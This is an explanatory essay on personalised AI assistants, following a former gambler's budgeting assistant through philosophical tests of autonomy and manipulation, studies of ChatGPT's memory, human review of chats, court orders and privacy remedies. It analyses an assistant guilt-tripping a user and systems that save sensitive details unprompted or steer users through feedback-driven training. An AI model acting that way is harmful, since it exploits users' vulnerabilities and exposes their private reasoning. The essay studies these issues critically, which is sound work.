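# Personalised AI assistants: autonomy, manipulation and the limits users set

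## What a personal AI assistant is, and what autonomy and manipulation mean

A personal AI assistant is a system, built on a language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person and adapts to that person. A language model is a program that learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Software around the model supplies it with information about the user and lets it search the web, send an email or make a payment. Siri and Alexa, the voice assistants that Apple and Amazon launched in the 2010s, carried out a narrow range of commands. Current assistants can take a loosely worded request, such as "sort out my bills for this month", and work out the steps.

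Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) wrote the first long treatment of the ethics of such systems, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Most of the 57 contributors worked for Google, which makes such assistants. They define an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, through ordinary language and in line with the user's expectations. They also argue that the features that make assistants helpful, such as fluent conversation and extensive personalisation, leave people open to improper influence. The reference to expectations in their definition becomes a problem when a user expects different things at different times.

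### A user who has stopped gambling

Suppose a person who has stopped gambling uses an assistant to keep a budget. The assistant can access the person's bank account and make payments from it. The person has told it never to bring up betting and to wait a day before making any payment above £50. Both rules are limits, meaning restrictions that users place on their own assistants. The day's wait is also a small commitment device, a way for someone to restrict their own later choices.

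Several parties have a stake in what the assistant does. The user wants the bills paid and, at least most of the time, wants to stay away from gambling. The provider, the company that runs the assistant and controls its model, settings and stored data, wants the user to keep using the product and possibly to pay for it. Advertisers want customers, and a lapsed gambler with money in the bank is a valuable one to a betting firm. Outsiders with no commercial tie to the assistant also have a stake, such as a partner who shares the tablet, a lender, or a thief who gets the password.

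These parties could use the stored fact that this person used to gamble in opposite ways. The assistant could avoid the subject, while a bookmaker could pick them out as someone to tempt. Gabriel and colleagues borrow a similar example, in which an online casino could use betting frequency to identify likely addicts, then offer each of them a "free bet" when their cursor movements suggest that they are about to leave. Gabriel and colleagues class this as exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

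### How an assistant comes to fit its user

Personalisation means changing an assistant's behaviour based on information the system has or infers about the user. There are five common ways to do it, and most products combine several.

| Method | How it works | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The user types standing rules into a settings page, and the software adds them to every conversation | "Never bring up betting" |
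| Saved memory | The software keeps short notes about the user and adds them to later conversations | "Stopped gambling in March, paying off a credit card" |
| Retrieval of old chats | The software searches past conversations and copies in passages that resemble the new question | An exchange from April about Saturdays being the hardest day |
| Connected accounts | The software fetches data from a bank, calendar or mailbox when a task calls for it | A statement that still shows old payments to a bookmaker |
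| Training on feedback | The provider adjusts the model itself, using people's ratings of its replies | The user's approval of cheerful replies goes into the next version |

Apart from training, all of these work by changing the text that the model receives. That is easy to miss, because the experience of using an assistant with memory is so much like talking to someone who knows you. But the model at the centre keeps no state between chats. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training settled, are the same after a conversation as before it. The appearance of memory comes about like this:

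1. In March the user mentions, in the middle of a question about rent, that they have stopped gambling.
2. The surrounding software picks out facts worth keeping, often by asking the model itself to do so, and files a note under the user's account: "User has stopped gambling."
3. The conversation ends, and the model retains nothing of it.
4. In May the user opens a new chat and asks how much money is left for the weekend.
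5. Before the question reaches the model, the software puts together one long text. It contains the provider's own instructions, the user's standing rules, the saved notes, perhaps some passages from older chats, and finally the question.
6. The model generates a reply to that whole text. Because the note is in there, the reply can take the gambling into account.

To retrieve old chats, the software adds a search to the step where it assembles the model's input. It typically converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. It then converts the new question the same way and copies the closest matches into the input. A question about having a nice Saturday may well match an old conversation about Saturday's bets, which would put betting back in the input even though the user wanted to avoid the subject.

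The rule "Never bring up betting" is also text that the model reads. It puts the word "betting" into every conversation, and it works only as far as the model complies with it. The day's wait could be another written instruction, or the provider could build it into the payment software, so that a £60 transfer does not go out for 24 hours whatever the model generates. On an ordinary day, the two versions look the same to the user.

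Training on feedback is harder to inspect and undo than a stored note, which a user can delete. If a model has become slightly more cheerful because many users, including this one, rated cheerful replies highly, there is no single entry to remove. Gabriel and colleagues point out that when a system keeps optimising on people's reactions, it becomes difficult to tell whether it is learning what they prefer or steering them towards behaviour that scores well. They add that personalisation may raise users' trust in an assistant, since replies that fit a person's circumstances seem more useful. They list restricting memory as one remedy but concede that it makes the assistant less useful. This matters for someone who needs the assistant to keep a note about their gambling so that it can avoid the subject.

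### Accounts of autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's life by reasons and values one would endorse on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into two groups. Competency conditions cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from serious self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on are in some sense the person's own.

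Suppose the user tells the assistant to skip the day's wait and move £60 to a betting account immediately. The accounts of autonomy differ on whether the assistant would respect the user's autonomy by obeying or by holding the payment.

Harry Frankfurt's answer, from a 1971 paper, starts with the fact that people have desires about their desires. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. If he takes the drug anyway, what moves him is "a force other than his own", in Frankfurt's words as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. A "wanton" has the same conflict but doesn't care which side wins. If the user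 in July is like the unwilling addict, holding the payment helps the user resist the craving. If the user has thought it over and now wholeheartedly wants to place an occasional bet, the March rule is out of date and holding the payment only obstructs them, though they might type the same sentence as the unwilling addict.

This view has well-known difficulties. To "identify" with a desire might mean only admitting that it is part of oneself, but plenty of addicts admit that. It might mean approving of the desire, but many traits that people don't approve of in themselves are authentically theirs. There is also a regress, because if a second-order desire makes a first-order one the person's own, something has to do the same for the second-order desire, which may itself be the product of pressure or propaganda. Frankfurt later appealed to the agent's satisfaction with their motives, which the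 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". That seems a weak safeguard for someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for a year, because an assistant that gradually and skilfully reshaped what the user wants would leave no resistance to notice.

Gerald Dworkin, who also built his account on reflective endorsement, addressed this worry more directly by adding a condition he calls procedural independence, which requires that the person's reflection be free of influences that subvert it. On his account, whether the July request counts as the user's own depends partly on how the user came to make it. A change of mind after a talk with a friend can qualify, but one that follows six weeks of paid hints from the provider does not, however sincere the user feels. Neither Frankfurt nor Dworkin rules out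 gambling as such. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, notes that this kind of approach makes any values compatible with autonomy, provided that people accept them on their own. Reath contrasts it with a stricter approach, on which an autonomous person must be able to correct their values by objective standards. On that view, a calm, considered return to ruinous betting could be treated as a sign that something has gone wrong.

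Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), lists three conditions for being the author of one's own life: the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. The ban on betting talk barely reduces the user's range of options, since they can still do nearly everything else. Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of acceptable options, so little is lost if betting is a bad option for this person. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, disagrees, arguing that for at least some people an adequate set of options may have to include bad ones. This objection would matter a good deal if the provider barred everyone with a gambling history from discussing sport, but it matters less as long as the ban is the user's own choice and they can lift it. On Raz's conditions, the serious danger in the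 example is that the bookmaker or the provider will interfere with the user's decisions and so undermine their independence.

Relational accounts, which feminist philosophers developed, start from the fact that people become and remain autonomous among other people. One reason for these accounts is Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses. She buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to the city where his job is, and gives her own preferences little weight, without inner conflict. She seems autonomous on Frankfurt's account because she identifies completely with her deference. Many feminists find that hard to accept. Marina Oshana argues instead that autonomy requires actual power and authority over the choices that shape one's life, regardless of how one feels about lacking them.

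Suppose the gambler's husband chose both rules and holds the password, and the gambler says this is fine. Frankfurt would look at whether the gambler means it, while Oshana would look at whether the gambler could change the rules after a change of mind. The same applies to a provider that can rewrite the settings overnight. Relational accounts also hold that depending on others is not in itself a failure of autonomy. People acquire the capacity for autonomy through parents, teachers and friends, and leaning on an assistant to get through Saturdays may be no worse than leaning on a friend. But a user who hands over every decision, and stops forming preferences at all, has become something like the Deferential Wife.

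None of these accounts is settled, but a person can set up an assistant without waiting for agreement. The accounts differ mainly on cases where someone sincerely changes their mind or willingly submits to another person's control, so those cases need care. Autonomy as a whole is also different from autonomy in one area. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who run their own lives but in some cases cannot control their smoking. The former gambler may be the same. Treating betting as a special case does not imply that the user is incompetent to decide about holidays or rent.

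### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

Rational persuasion influences people by giving them reasons they can assess. "You have £140 until the 28th, and the car insurance is due on the 25th" is rational persuasion if the figures are right and the assistant gives them because they bear on the decision. Coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, usually through a threat. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two. A working definition is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often while hiding its aim, though philosophers disagree about how to make this exact.

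Nudging makes it hard to say where manipulation begins. A nudge, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the term, is a deliberate change in how a choice is presented that steers people without taking any option away. An assistant that lists "move £50 to savings" above "keep £50 for the weekend" is nudging. Defenders of nudging say that something has to come first in the list, so choosing what comes first can't be manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies with the example of a packed subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. If Jones uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors, he isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable.

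Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that only some nudges are manipulative. Nutrition labels are not, because they help people think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it exploits a bias that customers are unaware of. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad, which is why there are more specific tests. Read literally, the definition covers little besides hypnosis and a hypothetical form of subliminal advertising that works. It leaves out guilt trips and nagging, because their victims are still thinking. If bypassing reason instead means any influence other than rational argument, the definition includes putting a graphic photograph on a cigarette packet and wearing a clean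 shirt to a job interview.

### Three tests and one sentence

On a Saturday, the same user asks the assistant to send £40 to a betting account. The amount is under the limit, so no wait applies. The assistant replies, "After what your family went through last year, do you really want to do this to them again?"

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. "Covertly" means that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. By this definition the sentence does not seem manipulative, because it is a guilt trip whose purpose any adult can see. That may change if the provider's system worked out from stored chats that this user gives way when the family comes up but is unmoved by figures, and chose the wording for that reason.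 The user could then see the guilt trip but would have no easy way to find out why it took this form.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks the hidden-influence test is fundamentally mistaken. In one of his counterexamples, taken from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of being drunk, and makes no secret of hoping that she will relapse, which she does. The rival hid nothing, yet it is hard to call this anything but manipulation. Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation the moment the victim sees through it. Whether manipulation occurred would then depend on how alert the victim was, and the natural remedy would be to educate victims and leave manipulators alone. This is a strong objection to Susser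 and colleagues' claim that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware. But they also say that the attempt to conceal is central to manipulation, and a person can attempt that and fail. Gorin's example remains a problem for both claims, because the rival doesn't try to conceal anything.

On Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them, whether or not it is done secretly. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something barely relevant to the choice. Whether the assistant's sentence is manipulative therefore depends on whether the guilt fits the situation. If last year's betting cost the family their rent, some guilt is appropriate, and the reminder draws attention to something that matters. If the family knows about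 the £40 and doesn't mind, the guilt is unwarranted.

Philosophers who favour tests of this kind disagree about whose standard of fit to use. In 1996 Noggle used what the influencer regards as fitting, while Jason Hanna uses what is in fact fitting. The difference is minor for human manipulators but matters in practice for an assistant. Nobody can say with confidence what a language model regards as excessive guilt, or whether it regards anything in any way at all, so the objective standard is much easier to apply.

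Noggle's test does not easily account for plain pressure, such as nagging, which need not give anyone a false or unfitting thought or feeling. In his 2025 "Mistake Account", he extends the test, arguing that pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their better judgement. On this account, the assistant would be manipulating a user who has calmly decided that the bet is fine and drops it only because the assistant has sent the same sentence nine times. Whether pressure works this way is disputed.

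Klenk's own test concerns how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator picks a method to get someone to do, think or feel a certain thing, and does not care whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, then changed the word to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because "careless" suggested someone lazy, when manipulators may plan with great care. He also explains why a machine can meet the test without having intentions. YouTube's "watch next" system meets it because the system's function is to keep people watching, and its choice of video is not explained by any aim of showing them why the video is worth their time.

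By this test, whether the assistant's sentence is manipulative depends on what the developers rewarded in training, and nobody can judge that from the wording. If they rewarded whatever stopped users from spending, or whatever kept them chatting, the sentence is manipulative, even if the guilt is appropriate and the goal is good. The same sentence may pass if they rewarded replies that help people see their own reasons. The provider holds the evidence, and the user sees very little of it.

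This is probably the most useful of the tests for AI systems, because it does not require knowing a machine's mental states. It is also very broad. Parents of small children count as manipulators much of the time, which Klenk accepts because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He identifies the risk of classifying all generative AI as manipulative as an open problem. A model that learned mainly from what raters happened to like might fail the test in almost everything it writes, and the label would then no longer distinguish the replies that a user should worry about.

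Even if the sentence is manipulative, it might be said to serve the user's autonomy, because it protects a decision the user made with a clear head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a close parallel, in which Irving manipulates Tonya so that she does not go back to an abusive partner she has resolved to leave. Most people would not condemn Irving overall, but many would still say it would have been better to find another way. This suggests that the manipulation counts against what he did even when it is justified. The assistant nearly always has another way. It can state the balance, mention that the user decided in March to stop, and ask whether that has changed.

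Showing that an assistant was manipulative does not by itself show that the user lost autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that the link needs empirical testing. They seem right, since a user may notice a guilt trip, dismiss it and decide exactly as they would have anyway.

### The order in which to judge an assistant

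The tests depend on different facts, so their order matters. The first step is to find out what the assistant stores and who can read it, since personalised influence needs information about the user to draw on. The second is to find out whom the assistant serves, including who pays for it and what its developers rewarded. Klenk's test cannot be applied without this. It then makes sense to test actual conversations for manipulation, measure how much the stored facts add to the assistant's influence, and track how the user's own judgement changes over some months.

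The user can then choose limits, knowing what they are meant to guard against. The user also has to check that the limits hold on bad days as well as good ones, and that nobody, whether provider, husband or thief, can turn them against the person they protect. Users cannot check all of this alone, so providers and the law have to guarantee the rest.

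## Finding out what the assistant stores and who can read it

If a user mentions gambling to the assistant in March, by summer the provider may hold the original chat, a saved note based on it, perhaps conclusions the software drew from later chats, and a bank feed that still shows payments to a bookmaker. No single screen shows all of this, so anyone taking an inventory has to check each source separately.

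1. Read the saved notes. In ChatGPT they are under Settings, then Personalization, Memory and "Manage memories".
2. Export the data. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. A ChatGPT export contains the chats, their dates, a list of the chats the user has shared and the ratings the user has given.
3. Ask the assistant what it has inferred. "Describe me based on our chats" is a prompt that OpenAI itself suggested when it upgraded ChatGPT's memory in 2025, as Gaertner (2026) shows in *A Durable Synthesis of You*. Google's tool for moving memories to its Gemini assistant supplies a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which then writes out what it has stored. Either answer may omit things or contain fresh guesses, so it needs checking against the notes and the export.
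4. List the connected accounts, both in the assistant's settings and in those of the bank or mailbox. Cutting a connection stops new data from arriving, but statements that the software has already copied into a chat may stay there.
5. Trace each note back to the message behind it, and mark it as stated, paraphrased or inferred.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, searched ChatGPT exports for the phrase "model set context updated", which marked each change to memory, and traced each change to the message that triggered it. A user can do the same with a text search, unless OpenAI has since changed the format.

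In the example, "User has stopped gambling" is something the user stated, and "User finds Saturdays hardest" is a fair paraphrase. "User has poor impulse control" is a conclusion the user may well dispute. "User enjoys football betting" could be wrong if the software inferred it from a question the user asked on behalf of a brother. The last two are the ones to correct or delete first.

### What two studies of ChatGPT's memory found

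Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data and donated it. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. For 96% of these entries, the researchers found no request to save anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased differently, but they would have to have missed many to change the result substantially. OpenAI does tell users that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted.

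The researchers used a language model to classify the entries by the definitions in European law, and it labelled 28% as containing personal data. This figure is rough, since the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. The legal definition is also broad enough that any note tied to an identifiable person's account arguably meets it, so the 28% is best read as the share of notes with details like a name, a job or a health problem. The law gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including health data. These appeared in only 7% of entries, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asks.

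The study also found psychological information in 52% of entries. Most of this is less intrusive than it sounds, because nearly three quarters of those entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Other entries were more intrusive. One recorded that the user found marijuana helped them slow down, and another that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

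The researchers describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said, but that figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. The average was 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. Word overlap is also weak evidence of accuracy. For example, one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which shares most of its words with the request and may be false.

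A better guide is the study's use of a model to rate how well the conversations supported each memory. The model classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some ratings were too low because the model did not have access to the files users had uploaded. Participants with any memories had about 32 each, so a typical list might contain two or three entries that the user never said and might not accept.

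Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analysed a larger set of 12,112 memories from 766 users. About 65% were mundane, such as a preference, a project or a fact about how someone likes to work. ChatGPT had written 99.4% of all the memories unprompted. Highly sensitive memories, including those about addiction, trauma and financial distress, made up 84 entries, or 0.7%. One described missed mortgage payments and a threat of foreclosure. Garimella calls this a first pass. A language model labelled the memories, and some of the labels may be wrong.

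The two studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest, because they classify memories differently. "User wants concise replies" is mundane by Garimella's standard, but psychological by the standard of Dash and colleagues because it expresses a desire. Garimella also found that 5.8% of memories identified other people, such as a spouse, a child or a colleague. The former gambler's list may therefore include details about family members that they never agreed to share.

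For this user, the averages matter less than the note about gambling, which is probably the most damaging thing on the list.

### Why private reasoning matters

Private reasoning means thinking something through, with or without a tool, unobserved by anyone who could use it against the thinker. The legal scholar Neil Richards calls this interest "intellectual privacy" and argues that people need it to form their own beliefs. New ideas usually start out half-formed and are often wrong. People have to explore them to find out which are wrong, and they drop most of them along the way. An observer may still hold them to an idea they dropped. People who expect this keep to safe questions, and their opinions become more conventional without their having tested the alternatives.

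Suppose the user types, "Would £10 on the final really be so bad?" The question may be part of deciding not to bet, but it could look like a relapse in a custody dispute, and a bookmaker would treat it as a sales lead. The accounts of autonomy that rest on reflection require that people can ask such questions, because nobody can endorse a decision on reflection without taking the alternative seriously. Some people in recovery want a sponsor or partner to see everything, which is compatible with Richards's argument as long as they choose the observer.

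Some evidence suggests that people explore less when they feel watched. Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell markedly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks publicised American internet surveillance. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Both studies are before-and-after comparisons, so other events may explain part of the change, and both concern surveillance by a state. EFF, the American digital rights group, predicts that users of AI systems would be "chilled" in the same way without privacy protections, but so far this is an argument by analogy.

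Many users now seem to have the opposite problem. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. These users don't feel watched, so they don't hold back. They can think freely, but they also leave a record that someone else can read later.

### Who can read the conversations

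The provider's staff and contractors may read a user's chats. Christakis compared the published policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that all five reserve the right for humans to read chats, for reasons such as safety, support and improving the product. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Anthropic keeps chats that its safety software has flagged for up to two years, and the numerical safety scores for up to seven. Google and Anthropic detach chats from the user's account before review, but a chat that mentions a husband's job, a town and a debt may still identify its writer. Users typically cannot find out whether anyone has read a particular conversation.

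All five also train on consumer chats by default. Users can usually opt out, but at two or more of the services, rating a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. Users who want to keep a personal conversation out of training would therefore need to avoid rating any reply in it. Companies can also use chats to select ads, as OpenAI has in its US tests of ads in ChatGPT since February 2026.

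Staff sometimes pass conversations to the police. OpenAI's software scans for signs of danger and flags chats to human reviewers, who report users they judge to pose "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Florida man whom police arrested after OpenAI reported his months of messages about killing his ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty. Few people would want the company to have kept quiet, and any case for private reasoning has to allow for such cases. Conversations about betting or debt fall far below OpenAI's stated threshold, though outsiders have little information about how often reviewers misjudge chats.

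Stored chats are useful to users and attractive to hackers because they contain so much in one place. Part 2 of Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) lists open databases, stolen credentials and leaks through sharing features among the incidents so far. A thief with the user's password could read the summary on the memory page, or produce another with the prompt from Google's import tool, instead of reading a year of conversations.

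The person most likely to read what the assistant stores may be someone at home. A partner who picks up a shared tablet can scroll through the chat history. They may also learn private details without searching, because if they ask about weekend plans while the user is still logged in, the assistant may draw on its saved notes and mention, for example, the user's gambling. A separate login and a screen lock prevent most of this.

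### What courts have decided

A deleted chat may still be stored. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that consumers had erased. The order came in a copyright case that news organisations had brought against the company. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ended that September.

The plaintiffs then asked for the logs, and OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations and produce only those. Judge Wang instead ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified chats, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, as the ABA Journal reports in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Judge Stein reasoned that users had voluntarily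 shared their chats with OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls were secretly recorded. He also relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the material. In March, Judge Wang added 88 million more logs, though nearly all the users in both sets had no connection to the case.

Other rulings concern people whose own chats become evidence against them. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to work out possible defences, and the FBI found the documents when it searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that attorney-client privilege did not cover them. This privilege keeps a client's talks with a lawyer out of court, but Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic had warned in its privacy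 policy that it might disclose data to third parties. Rakoff also refused work-product protection, which shields material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative.

Other courts have disagreed on work product. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's AI-assisted preparation in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons". The law firm Jones Walker describes two more such rulings from June 2026. A Texas judge held that a litigant's ChatGPT conversations were protected work product, and a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, argues that Judge Rakoff got the doctrine wrong because the federal rules explicitly cover material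 that parties prepare for themselves.

These later rulings do little for the former gambler. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, so it does not cover a midnight question about a £10 bet. In a divorce or a dispute over money, the other side can ask for chats relevant to the case. A judge may refuse a demand for the whole account, as the New York judge did, but a narrower request for messages about gambling would be harder to resist.

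The police face a higher barrier if they go to the provider. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that both prompts and replies are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act, the American law that limits when providers may disclose people's messages, and in practice the government generally needs a warrant for contents. But the police often ask to see the phone instead, and most people agree. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs in only 12 court cases over two years. Investigators also collect evidence that courts never see, so the true number is higher, but the risk to any one user is still small.

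### Is a chatbot just another confidant?

For someone worried only about court orders, telling a secret to a chatbot is fairly similar to telling a friend or writing it in a diary. Conversations with a friend aren't privileged either, and a judge can make the friend testify. Courts can also demand private writing. The order for 88 million more chat logs also made OpenAI hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

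The comparison with a friend fails in other respects. Gaertner points out that a log, unlike a friend, doesn't forget, misremember or check in. A friend also has no contractors who could read what was said. People seem to tell chatbots at least as much as they tell each other, partly because they don't expect a chatbot to judge them, but the company that receives these frank disclosures owes them much less than a friend or a doctor would.

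The courts are split over a version of the same question. Judge Rakoff, quoting a law professor, wrote that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which nobody can have with Claude. On his view, a chatbot is a third party that can never be a confidant in the legal sense. On the Michigan court's view, typing to a chatbot is more like writing in a notebook. That seems the better description of what the user is doing, but the company that provides the chatbot keeps a copy. Preventing the company from reading that copy would satisfy much of the case for private reasoning.

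### What each remedy leaves exposed

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Keeps a conversation out of the history and the saved notes | The provider can still read it, and ChatGPT and Grok keep it for about 30 days |
| Deletion | Removes a chat from the history and later from the provider's main systems | Notes based on the chat, copies that reviewers have read, anything a court has ordered the provider to preserve |
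| Model on the user's own device | Answers without sending the conversation to a provider | Everything on the device, if someone unlocks, steals or seizes it |
| Encrypted processing | Runs the model on hardware that hides the conversation from the provider | The user's screen, any copies the user keeps, flaws in the hardware or software |
| Sealed Mode (a proposal) | Walls off sensitive chats from training, advertising and routine review | Exceptional safety reviews, and whatever the user types outside it |

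A temporary chat is the easiest protection against a partner who shares the user's tablet, but it protects much less against the provider or a court. The drawback is that an assistant that doesn't load the saved notes can't use them to avoid the subject of betting.

The user has to delete the note as well as the chat, since one can remain after the other is deleted. It is best to do this routinely, because deleting things once a dispute has begun is dangerous. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a tire salesman whose former employer was suing him asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The employer found the question and accused him of tampering with evidence, and the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

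Running a model at home keeps conversations away from the provider's staff and contractors and out of its training data. Christakis notes that such models are usually smaller and less capable, often lack memory and web access, and require suitable hardware and some skill to set up. A local model would not have helped Heppner, because his documents were in his house.

Encrypted processing is meant to give the same privacy with a large model on a remote machine. The user's phone checks a signed statement of which software the machine is running. If that matches an approved version, the phone encrypts the message so that only a protected area of the machine can decrypt it. The model produces its reply inside that area, and the machine sends it back encrypted. Apple has run a system of this kind since 2024. In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat on WhatsApp and its Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing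 a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations" and that it does not save them. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) considers it a better place for sensitive questions than a normal AI chat, though some of Meta's assurances still need verification. Users have to rely on outside experts for that.

A provider that cannot see a conversation cannot intervene in it, for example when a user is suicidal because of gambling debts. The model can still suggest a helpline, but no human reviewer will notice if it doesn't.

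Christakis's proposed Sealed Mode is meant to keep some of the benefits of memory. It would be a clearly labelled part of the app, initially for health and wellbeing. The provider would not train on these chats, use them for advertising or sample them for quality checks, and would delete them quickly by default. Staff could read them only in rare, defined emergencies, with an audit trail. The user could keep a small profile there, with details such as conditions and medication, and view or delete it at any time. Encryption would back up these protections where possible, so that users would not have to rely on a policy. Part 2 presents Meta's launch of Incognito Chat as a vindication of the idea, but the launch supports only the encryption part of the proposal, because Incognito Chat does not keep any memory.

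The sealed profile would suit the former gambler's late-night conversations but not the budgeting, because the general assistant makes the payments and Christakis wants the profile never to influence it. The user would still have to tell the general assistant something. Dash and colleagues tested software that rewrites requests to reveal less, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a small trial with 36 questions, nearly all the rewritten versions revealed less about the person, and roughly nine in ten were still as useful. Anyone can do this by hand. It works for the limit on payments, because the assistant can hold those above £50 for a day without knowing why, but not for the ban on betting talk, which has to name the subject.

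## Working out whom the assistant serves, compared with platforms that live on tracking

Whether a provider uses the note about gambling for or against the user will depend a good deal on who pays the provider. Social networks are a useful comparison because advertisers have funded them for about twenty years, long enough for researchers to study the results.

### How a tracking platform earns its money

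A surveillance-based platform earns money by tracking people and selling the chance to influence them. Facebook, the standard example, records what people look at and like on its own pages. Many other companies' websites also carry the Meta Pixel, code that reports visits to Facebook's owner, Meta. In February 2025 the Observer, a British newspaper, tested 150 gambling websites and found that 52 sent visitors' data to Meta without explicit consent. Meta may therefore hold a record of a person's gambling after they have stopped, even if they never told Meta about it.

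Meta's software uses these records to predict, for example, how likely a person is to click on a particular ad or buy something afterwards. Whenever a slot opens in the person's feed, the software runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach someone like them. Roughly speaking, it multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of the result the advertiser wants, adjusts for the quality of the ad, and shows the ad with the highest total. A separate ranking picks the ordinary posts around the ads, favouring those likely to keep people scrolling, since more scrolling means more slots to sell.

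In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies that depend on tracking treat human experience as free raw material. They collect far more data than they need to run the service, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions. She also argues that the surest way to make a prediction come true is to influence the behaviour, so companies drift from watching people to steering them. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game whose makers charged businesses for the players it brought to them.

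Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's sales pitch at face value. Some experiments support him. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) switched off some of eBay's search ads and found that most of the money had been wasted. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on an ad for the word "eBay" used the ordinary link instead, and the other ads mainly reached regular customers who would have bought anyway. Those ads were matched to search words, not to users' tracked history, so the result is only indirect evidence about Facebook.

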